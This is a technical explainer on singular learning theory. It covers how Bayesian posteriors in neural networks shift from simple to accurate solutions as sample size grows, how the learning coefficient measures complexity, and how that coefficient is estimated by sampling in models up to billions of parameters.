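# Phase Transitions in Learning as Sample Size Grows: The Account from Singular Learning Theory

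## Bayesian learning, neural networks and the role of sample size

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are the best-known example. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades. One of its predictions is that the solution that best accounts for the data can change abruptly as the number of training examples, n, grows. Researchers call such a change a phase transition.

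Suppose a learning problem has two solutions, one simple and fairly accurate, the other complex and more accurate. According to singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner favors the simple solution when the number of examples, n, is small and the complex one when n is large. The switch happens fairly quickly around a critical value of n.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A statistical model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. Each w assigns a probability p(x|w) to every possible observation x. The loss of w on an example x is −log p(x|w), so less probable examples have higher loss. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical loss, L_n(w), and the average loss over the true data distribution is the population loss, L(w).

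A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of w. It begins with a prior, φ(w), which holds before any data arrive. The likelihood of w is the probability that w gives to the whole data set. For independent examples this is a product of n probabilities, which equals exp(−n L_n(w)). Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

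p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w))

A coin example illustrates the effect of n in this formula. Let w be the probability of heads, either 0.5 for a fair coin or 0.6 for a loaded one, and suppose that 60% of tosses come up heads, however many there are. The average loss per toss is then 0.693 for the fair coin and 0.673 for the loaded one, a gap of about 0.02. The loaded coin's likelihood is 1.2 times the fair coin's after 10 tosses, 7.5 times after 100, and more than 500 million times after 1,000. This ratio grows exponentially because n multiplies the constant gap in the exponent.

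If the fair coin starts with 99% of the prior, the loaded coin has only 7% of the posterior after 100 tosses. The two are equally probable at about 228 tosses, and by 400 the loaded coin has 97% of the posterior.

Whether that is sudden depends on the scale. The posterior probability of the loaded coin rises gradually around toss 228, taking about 220 tosses to go from 10% to 90%. A stronger prior for the fair coin moves the crossing to a larger n without lengthening this rise. With starting odds of a trillion to one for the fair coin, the crossing comes at about 1,370 tosses, but the rise still takes about 220, so a plot of the posterior begins to look like a step.

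### The regular case

If w can take any value between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, the switch disappears. The posterior is a single hump near 0.6, and more data only narrow it, from a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 tosses to about 0.005 after 10,000.

The coin is now a regular model, which means it meets two conditions given in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020). Different parameters must produce different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive-definite. This matrix measures how much the model's predictions change when w moves a little in each direction, so the second condition means that every small move changes the predictions. Under these conditions the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies, so the posterior converges to a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameter, and the inverse of the Fisher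 matrix controls its spread (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*).

The same picture puts a price on parameters. The free energy of a model is minus the logarithm of the total prior-weighted likelihood of the data, so a low value means that the model as a whole, prior included, predicted the data well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the price through volume. With d parameters, the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2). The prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of this is (d/2) log n. For large n the free energy is therefore roughly

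n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter. Each parameter costs half a log n: about 3.5 units of total loss at n = 1,000, and 4.6 at n = 10,000. Statisticians use this expression to choose between models, under the name of the Bayesian information criterion.

Taken at face value, the criterion would almost never select a deep network, because d is so large. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, since the criterion's derivation requires a regular model.

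### Why neural networks break the picture

A very small network is enough to show the failure. Let it have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

f(x) = q₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + q₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

Here ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and f has seven parameters. Multiplying w₁ and b₁ by any positive number and dividing q₁ by the same number leaves f unchanged. Every setting with a working unit therefore lies on a curve of settings that have the same function and loss, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate along that curve.

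Rescaling removes one direction for each working unit, everywhere in parameter space. A dead unit removes three. With w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −3, for example, the input to the second unit is negative for every allowed x, so the unit outputs 0 and small changes to w₂, b₂ or q₂ don't affect f. When both units work and bend the graph of f at different points, five directions affect f: the position and size of each bend, and the constant c. Only three directions affect f when one of the units is dead.

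So one network has regions of different effective size. *Phase Transition in Machine Learning*, a short online explainer, describes such a machine as containing many smaller models, each a singularity of the larger one. In the example, functions in the dead-unit region have at most one bend, so they fit worse if the true function has two. But a larger share of the settings around that region's best point do nearly as well as the best point itself. This favors the simple solution from the start, much as the 99% prior did in the coin example, although nobody has stated a belief in simple functions. The learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity, makes the comparison exact.

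A regular model has no such variation. If its loss had two separate minima, both would have the same (d/2) log n term, which would cancel when the two were compared.

The two-unit network is typical. Murfet and colleagues prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every setting where some hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. Their proof uses only the rescaling symmetry, which they note is just one source of degeneracy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many others. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights preserves the function, but it produces separate copies of a solution rather than a continuous valley. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a much larger symmetry in their attention layers. The query weights can be multiplied by an invertible matrix if the key weights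 are multiplied by a matching inverse. For queries and keys of 64 dimensions, this gives 4,096 directions in which the parameters can move without changing the output.

### What the physics analogy covers

The term "phase transition" comes from statistical physics, and part of the analogy with Bayesian learning is exact. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) matches the two subjects term by term. The negative log-likelihood, n L_n(w), corresponds to energy, and the posterior corresponds to a system in thermal equilibrium. Free energy has the same definition in both subjects.

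Boiling water illustrates the competition between energy and entropy. The liquid has lower energy, while the vapour has higher entropy because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways. At normal pressure, the stable phase changes from liquid to vapour at 100°C. In learning, loss plays the role of energy, and the volume of parameter settings that fit about equally well plays the role of entropy. Adding data works like cooling, because it makes differences in loss matter more relative to differences in volume. At the critical sample size, two regions have equal free energy, and beyond it the region with lower loss holds more of the posterior.

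Some features of phase transitions in physics do not apply to Bayesian learning. Physical transitions are perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and Watanabe warns that this limit may not exist for neural networks, whose structure is not homogeneous. At any finite n the posterior shifts smoothly, as it did for the coin, even if the shift is steep. Exact Bayesian learning also has no equivalent of water that stays liquid above its boiling point. The posterior at n = 1,000 depends on the prior and the 1,000 examples, not on which region had the most posterior probability at n = 900.

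There is also a dispute about how literally to take the singularities. The essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* treats exact singularities as an idealisation, comparable to the symmetries of condensed-matter physics. Physicists first found many phase transitions in idealised symmetric models, then applied what they had learned more broadly. On this view, the theory can be useful even if no trained network is exactly at a singularity.

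### Three kinds of sudden change

Researchers use "phase transition" for three different things, and confusing them causes much of the trouble in this subject.

The Bayesian phase transitions that matter most here happen as the sample size n grows while the model, the prior and the true distribution stay fixed. The posterior mass moves from one region of parameter space to another. In an online comment, Murfet classes this as a first-order transition in the physicist's sense, like boiling.

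The posterior can also jump at a fixed n when a hyperparameter varies. Watanabe's example is mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several simple distributions. One hyperparameter of the prior controls how evenly the blend is divided, and when it passes a critical value, the posterior moves to a different region. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) studies another hyperparameter, the inverse temperature β, which turns the likelihood into exp(−nβ L_n(w)). In three kinds of singular model, raising β concentrated the posterior on regions with fewer degrees of freedom, and the fluctuations peaked near the transitions. Since β multiplies n in the exponent, raising it is similar to increasing the sample size, but it adds no new data and so also amplifies the chance features of the sample.

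The remaining kind of phase transition occurs during a training run and involves no posterior. Practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters, measures the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters a short way downhill, and repeats. It produces one setting of w at a time. It also reuses its data, so the number of steps is a poor guide to n. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, trained a small network on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes in batches of 20, so n stayed at 1,000 throughout the 225,000 steps.

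During such runs, the loss often stays on a plateau for a long time before dropping. Chen and colleagues call the move from one plateau to the next a dynamical transition. Murfet places it in the theory of dynamical systems and says its link to Bayesian phase transitions is not obvious. Chen and colleagues also find no necessary relation between the two, but conjecture that one usually accompanies the other.

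### How the theory developed

Hartigan showed in 1985 that the standard large-sample results fail for mixtures of normal distributions, and in 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui raised a similar difficulty for neural networks. Watanabe later developed a theory for such models using algebraic geometry, in particular Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which allows a change of coordinates that gives the loss a simple form near even a complicated singularity. He derived a large-sample formula for the free energy that holds for both singular and regular models.

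*Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018) set out singular learning theory, and both discuss phase transitions of the posterior.

Deep learning researchers paid little attention to singular learning theory at first. Murfet and colleagues, then at the University of Melbourne, noted this in 2020 in a paper they offered as an invitation to the subject. In 2021 Liam Carroll completed a master's thesis at the same university on phase transitions in neural networks. In 2023 Lau, Wei and Murfet proposed a way to estimate the learning coefficient near a single trained solution, which made measurements possible on networks too large to analyse by hand. Chen and colleagues used this method the same year to compare Bayesian and dynamical transitions.

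Watanabe's 2024 review counts jumps between parameter regions among the problems for AI alignment, because they make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. Work since then has mostly concerned networks trained by SGD. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists several such studies from 2025 and 2026, and Elliott and colleagues have extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The mathematics behind these studies is still Bayesian. Levine's survey of September 2026 describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and lists connecting the two as an open problem.

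## Measuring complexity with the learning coefficient

Near the dead-unit solution of the two-unit network, a relatively large share of parameter settings do almost as well as the best one. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast that share shrinks as the allowed gap in population loss narrows. Its definition uses only the population loss and the parameter space, but the posterior can be used to estimate λ in networks too large for exact calculation.

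### The volume law

Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that if the loss is an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) on a bounded parameter space, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly optimal even at a strict tolerance. In singular learning theory, such a solution counts as simple.

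The easiest case is a single parameter w between −1 and 1 with excess loss (loss above the minimum) w². The values of w within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the interval 10 times shorter.

With d parameters and excess loss w₁² + … + w_d², the parameter settings within the tolerance ε fill a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The excess loss of every regular model has this form near its best parameter, apart from stretching. For singular models, the (d/2) log n term in the Bayesian information criterion becomes λ log n.

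Now let the excess loss be a²b², with a and b between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, this is the loss of the tiny network f(x) = abx when the true function is zero. A setting is within the tolerance if ab is at most √ε. When a is below √ε, every b qualifies, which gives an area of √ε. For larger a, b can go up to √ε/a, and integrating this from a = √ε to a = 1 adds √ε log(1/√ε). In total

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

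so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Either a = 0 or b = 0 is enough for zero loss, and the logarithm comes from the corner where these two lines meet.

The table below compares four losses by the share of the unit square that lies within each tolerance. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses the last one, a²b⁴, to show how slowly the volume can shrink.

| Excess loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
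|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 53% | 19% | 6.2% | 1/4 | 1 |

The losses a² and a²b² have the same λ, but their areas differ eightfold at the strictest tolerance because their multiplicities differ. The ratio between the areas grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, whereas a difference in λ changes the area by a power of ε.

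The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted in bits. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau, Furman and colleagues point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that it then takes λ more bits to pick out the settings that meet the stricter tolerance. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so it needs 500 more bits for every halving.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this precise for data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model, and the sender wants to transmit n examples. The sender first sends one parameter setting, rounded to limited precision, and then the examples, encoded with the probabilities that setting assigns them. Finer rounding shortens the code for the examples but lengthens the code for the setting. The best tolerance ε is of order 1/n, because a finer one would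 add more to the setting's code than it saves on the examples. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives the length of the setting's code, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a bounded term.

### Counting directions, and where the count fails

We can often find λ without computing a volume. If the best settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, λ is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves a version of this rule for the map from parameters to predictions. The rank of this map is the number of independent directions in which the predictions change. If the rank is constant in a neighborhood, λ is half the rank. For example, the excess loss (u + v)² has two parameters but depends only on their sum, so λ = 1/2.

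The two-unit network has five effective directions at the complex solution, where both units work, and three at the simple one, where one unit is dead. If the loss rises quadratically in those directions, λ is 5/2 at the complex solution and 3/2 at the simple one.

The rule also applies to some large models. Consider a network that multiplies a d-dimensional input by an r × d matrix W₁ and then by a d × r matrix W₂. It has 2dr parameters. Inserting an invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between W₂ and W₁ leaves their product unchanged, so the parameters can vary in r² directions without changing the network's output. If the product W₂W₁ has full rank r, then λ = (2dr − r²)/2. With d = 100 and r = 50, λ is 3,750, compared with 5,000 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

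The count can give the wrong λ where the best settings do not form a smooth surface. For the excess loss a²b², λ is 1/2 at the origin, but the rule gives 0 because all second derivatives vanish there. The excess loss (a² − b³)² is zero along a curve with a cusp, or sharp point, at the origin. At every other point on the curve, one direction leads off it and λ is 1/2. At the cusp, the extra volume of low-loss settings nearby lowers λ to 5/12.

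Mathematicians handle such points by resolution of singularities. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of coordinates, w = g(u), after which the excess loss is locally a plain product of powers, and so is the factor by which g stretches volume, apart from a smooth function that is never zero:

excess loss = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), volume factor ∝ u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)

For a single coordinate u, integrating u^h over the region where u^(2k) is at most ε gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The coordinate whose volume shrinks most slowly as ε approaches 0 determines the overall exponent, so λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this minimum at one point.

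The loss a²b² already has the required form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the cusp, the substitution a = u³v, b = u² turns the loss into u¹²(v² − 1)² and contributes a volume factor of 2u⁴. The coordinate u gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. Away from the sharp point, near v = 1 or v = −1, the factor (v² − 1)² gives 1/2. The learning coefficient is the smaller of these two values, so λ = 5/12.

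Finding such coordinates for a real network is very hard. Exact values of λ are known for linear networks of any depth and for some networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) notes that general formulas are still largely missing, and derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. For example, a network with one input, three hidden units with the swish activation and one output has six weights, so a regular model of its size would have λ = 3. When the true function is zero, the bound gives at most 1. With a single input, the bound equals the exact values found in earlier work, but with more inputs it can be higher than the true value.

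### The coefficient of a single solution

The volume law above covers the whole parameter space, but a trained network sits near one solution. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a small ball around a local minimum w* of the population loss. The exponent of this restricted volume is the local learning coefficient, λ(w*). The ball must contain no parameter setting with lower loss than w*, and none with equal loss and a lower coefficient. Every ball around a saddle point contains settings with lower loss, so the definition does not carry over directly to saddle points. Watanabe's original λ is the smallest local coefficient among the global minima.

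A parameter count gives every solution of a network the same complexity, as do classical measures such as the VC dimension, which describe the whole class of functions the network can express. The local learning coefficient differs between solutions and also depends on the data distribution. It can be much smaller than the parameter count. For a network with 1.9 million parameters trained to classify handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated λ(w*) at about 1,000, compared with 930,000 for a regular model of the same size.

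Another approach measures complexity by flatness, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It treats a minimum with small curvatures as simple. For neural networks the usual formula, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, has no finite value, because the free directions make the determinant zero. Sums of curvatures are finite, but they depend on how the parameters express the function. Take f(x) = abx again, this time with the true function x, so that the excess loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same function. Their curvatures add up to 4 and about 200, but λ is 1/2 at both.

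This agreement is general, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters stretches volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants near w*. This factor can change c in the volume law, but not λ or m. The volume V(ε) at a fixed tolerance does change, so the invariance holds only for the limiting exponent.

Low λ still does not mean simple in an absolute sense. Lau and colleagues make this point with a one-parameter model

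f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity sits at w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. The lookup table sits at w = 0, where the loss rises only as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. This model therefore favors the lookup table. Lau and colleagues wrote the example partly in answer to the critic Joar Skalse, who had objected that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ is circular. They accept the objection for models in general. They suspect that in real networks, where parameters act more like source code than like tuning knobs, the two kinds of simplicity may be closer, but they have no proof.

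### Estimating λ by sampling

The estimator of Lau and colleagues calculates λ from an average excess loss. Suppose m = 1, so the volume of settings with excess loss below K grows as K^λ. The density of settings at excess loss K is then proportional to K^(λ−1). Weighting each setting by exp(−tK), as a posterior does, gives an average excess loss of exactly λ/t, so multiplying the average by t recovers λ.

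In practice the starting point is the posterior near the trained parameters w*, with two changes:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Setting the inverse temperature β below 1 spreads out the posterior. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following a 2013 theorem of Watanabe. At β = 1, the posterior is so concentrated that chance differences between the empirical and population loss matter about as much as the geometry. At β = 1/log n, the geometry dominates, and for large n the estimate is correct on average. Its random error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which falls very slowly as n grows. For λ = 100, it is about 2.7 at n = 1,000 and 1.9 at n = 1,000,000.

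The γ term is a quadratic penalty that pulls the samples back towards w*, instead of confining them to a ball with a hard boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this substitution leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Starting at w*, each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

where L_B is the loss on a small random batch, η is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every coordinate. The gradient pulls towards low loss, the restraint pulls towards w*, and the noise keeps the chain moving. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The estimate is then

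λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*))

With a million examples, for instance, nβ is about 72,000. If the average loss of the sampled settings is 0.01 higher than the trained network's, λ̂ is about 720.

Ji and colleagues derive a formula that makes the roles of β and γ clearer. If the loss were exactly quadratic around w*, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, perfect sampling would give

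λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

A direction adds one half to the sum if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. This ratio therefore sets the resolution of the estimate. Any real estimate has finite resolution, whereas the definition of λ corresponds to infinitely fine resolution.

The remaining settings affect how well the chain samples. Lau and colleagues describe these effects from their experience with linear networks:

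| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint γ | The chain can drift to a region of lower loss, making the estimate negative | The samples reflect the restraint instead of the loss |
| Step size η | The chain has not spread out when sampling ends, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Computing time is wasted |

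They regard the step size as the most important setting. To tune it, they recommend a check from a related sampler, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error, and they aim for an average acceptance probability of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value indicates large errors and means the step should be smaller, although their paper mistakenly reverses this advice. They also discard the early part of each chain, and in their main tests they used only the last 10% of the steps, after the sampled loss had stopped rising.

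### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks provide the best test because their learning coefficient can be calculated exactly, using a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. Their layers multiply by matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Lau and colleagues generated 545 such networks at random, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random, often reduced, rank. The estimates stayed close to the exact values over the whole range, at the true parameters and at solutions that SGD had found using the same data as the estimation.

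The conditions were favorable, since the true function lay within the model, the data had almost no noise, and the experimenters tuned the sampler separately for each size class. The comparison also assumes that the coefficient varies little between minima, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient over all global minima, while the experiments measured one minimum at a time.

No exact values were available for small ReLU networks, so Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step and corrects its numerical errors. The two samplers' estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that random batches introduce little error, though the restraint or the temperature could cause the same error in both samplers. In another test, they rescaled two adjacent ReLU layers over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate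 stayed constant, as the theory requires. To get this result, they had to adjust each parameter's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

Results from other researchers are more mixed. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained the two-matrix network described above with d = 100 and r between 1 and 100. The estimates had the predicted quadratic shape, but the fitted coefficients were 13 to 14% below the exact ones.

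In the same work, estimates for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 fell below half the degree, the theoretical value that Lakkapragada expected for a regular model. Finite resolution is a likely cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 changes the mean squared error by less than a ten-millionth, so that direction has little effect on the sampler. The experiment also used only 500 examples, which cannot determine more than 500 coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes the shortfall to different polynomials that agree on the interval from which the inputs came, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

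Negative estimates are the most obvious failure, since λ is never negative. They arise when the samples have lower loss on average than w*, either because training stopped short of a minimum or because the chain moved to a region of lower loss. Ji and colleagues analyze a single quadratic direction whose true minimum lies at a distance b from w*. When the restraint is weak, the estimate is roughly ½ − nβb²/2, which is negative once b exceeds 1/√(nβ). With nβ = 72,000, a distance of 0.004 is enough. Solutions with a very small λ are the most prone to negative estimates, because even a slight drop in loss outweighs their small positive contribution. A smaller step, a shorter chain or a stronger restraint can prevent negative values, but the chain then explores less of the neighborhood.

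No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly in such landscapes. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) reviewed the existing convergence results and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when the network has two or more layers. Earlier work proves that a close relative of SGLD, which uses exact gradients, diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. SGLD nonetheless recovers local coefficients, and Hitchcock and Hoogland consider explaining this an open theoretical problem.

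Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the linear networks into a benchmark in which the same network has solutions of different degeneracy. They compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a variant of SGLD that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, called RMSProp preconditioning.

For ordinary nonlinear networks, researchers mostly compare estimates of λ made with fixed sampler settings. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The estimates therefore showed differences between networks that the training loss did not, but the true λ of these networks is unknown.

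### Billion-parameter models

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the preconditioned sampler with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, and ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

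These settings are far from those of the linear-network tests, where a million examples and γ = 1 gave a threshold curvature γ/(nβ) of about 0.000014. For Pythia it was 10. If the quadratic formula is even roughly right, the Pythia estimates include only very steep directions. This may help explain why the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, values that Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. They also report that sampling was unstable in their setting at the theoretically justified β = 1/log n, and that the estimates change with β when in principle they should not. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and do not treat the numbers as true values of λ.

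As an independent check, they measured how far each checkpoint could be compressed by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. A solution with a low λ should tolerate coarser rounding, because the region of nearly equal loss around it is larger. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98.

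This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the R². The fits leave out checkpoints that lie off the line, and both λ and the compression measure rise during training, so plotting the compression measure against the training step gives a similar curve. Other kinds of compression agreed less well with λ. Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank versions gave the expected trend for most models, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest one. Randomly removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare with λ.

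Ji and colleagues identified three gaps in earlier work on estimates at this scale. Nobody had compared the estimates with an independently identified mechanism. Nobody had a reference for how far the samples could move the weights before the model no longer behaved like the original. And nobody had distinguished the estimates from plain curvature, as measured by the Fisher information matrix, which researchers can compute without singular learning theory.

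To supply all three, they studied the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on bracket matching, where the model must predict the correct closing bracket. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and other components by switching off parts of the model and measuring the effect. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

Standard SGLD failed the distance test. Under the usual restraint, sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the restraint was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the restraint. Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with random displacements of one component at a time and kept only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

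Inside that region, the average loss for small displacements matched the quadratic approximation to within 0.04%, and the correction to the estimate was also a small fraction of a percent. The estimate was thus effectively a count of the directions steeper than a threshold. With a true λ, the count would settle at a fixed value as the resolution became finer. In Pythia the count kept growing, because the curvatures range from steep to flat without a gap. At the attainable resolutions, then, the components had no single number of constrained directions to report as λ.

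The estimates were still related to function at the final checkpoint, where switching off components with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.64). But within the bracket circuit, changes in a component's estimate over training were almost uncorrelated with changes in its importance (0.09), since these components mostly grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one synthetic task, and when they repeated the final-checkpoint comparison on brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

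## How more data shifts the preference from simple to accurate solutions

The free energy of a region of parameter space depends on how well its best setting fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. The contribution from fit grows in proportion to the sample size n, while the contribution from nearby settings grows only in proportion to log n. As n increases, fit therefore matters more, and the preference shifts from simple to accurate solutions.

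### From the volume law to the free energy

The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, where Z_n is the total prior-weighted likelihood of the data:

Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

Let w₀ be a setting with the lowest population loss, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss of w. The factor exp(−n L_n(w₀)) does not depend on w, so it comes out of the integral and contributes n L_n(w₀) to the free energy. The remaining integrand contains the empirical excess loss, L_n(w) − L_n(w₀). Watanabe notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that replacing this with K(w) changes the free energy only by a random amount that stays bounded as n grows.

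The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where the excess loss K(w) is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where K(w) is well above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly the prior probability of the settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best. If the prior is smooth and positive near the best settings, this probability follows the volume law with some constant c. Setting ε = 1/n gives c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

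A more careful calculation groups the settings by their excess loss ε and weights each group by exp(−nε). After the substitution t = nε, the leading dependence on n comes out of the integral, which leaves

∫ φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw ≈ c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(λ+1) is a number that depends only on λ. Taking minus the logarithm and adding back n L_n(w₀) gives the free energy formula:

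F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

In the previous section, the code for a parameter setting had the same length, λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The free energy is the length of the whole message, which is the length of the data encoded with the best setting plus the length of the code needed to specify a setting precisely enough.

Two of the earlier losses illustrate the size of the terms, assuming a uniform prior on the unit square and n = 1,000, and omitting the n L_n(w₀) term. For the excess loss a², the integral is 0.028 and the free energy is 3.57, of which λ log n accounts for 3.45. For a²b², λ log n is also 3.45, but the integral is 0.124 and the free energy is 2.08. The free energy is lower mostly because a²b² has a higher multiplicity.

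Watanabe's proof shows why sampling noise affects only the bounded term. In the coordinates from Hironaka's theorem, n times the empirical excess loss has the form t − √t ξ, where t is n times the population excess loss and ξ is a random function that converges in distribution as n grows. Both t and √t ξ stay of order 1 in the region that dominates the integral, so the noise multiplies Z_n by a random factor but does not change the power of n.

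Besides the assumptions behind the volume law, the proof requires a condition on noise. For each w near the optimum, the log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and w must have a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean. Watanabe notes that this holds whenever the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but may fail otherwise.

The singular formula uses w₀, the best setting for the population, while the regular formula uses ŵ, the best setting for the sample. In a regular model that can represent the truth, n L_n(w₀) exceeds n L_n(ŵ) by a constant, d/2, on average. The excess is also bounded in singular models, but Watanabe warns that it can be much larger than d/2, because a singular model has more ways to fit the chance features of a sample. Using ŵ in the singular formula would therefore make the model look better than it is.

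### Dividing parameter space into phases

Statisticians originally used free energy to choose between separate models. Watanabe's 2012 paper gives an example using linear maps from six inputs to six outputs, where the competing models allow ranks from 1 to 6 and the true map has rank 3. With 500 examples, the estimated free energy was lowest for rank 3 in all 100 simulated data sets. The estimate for rank 2 was about 3,000 higher on average, but the estimates for ranks 4, 5 and 6 were only 7, 12 and 17 higher.

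This asymmetry comes from the formula. A model of rank 2 misses part of the true map, which adds to its loss on every example. A model of rank 6 fits as well as one of rank 3, but its λ is 17 instead of 13.5. With ten times as much data, the penalty for rank 2 would grow about tenfold, while the λ log n part of the penalty for rank 6 would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

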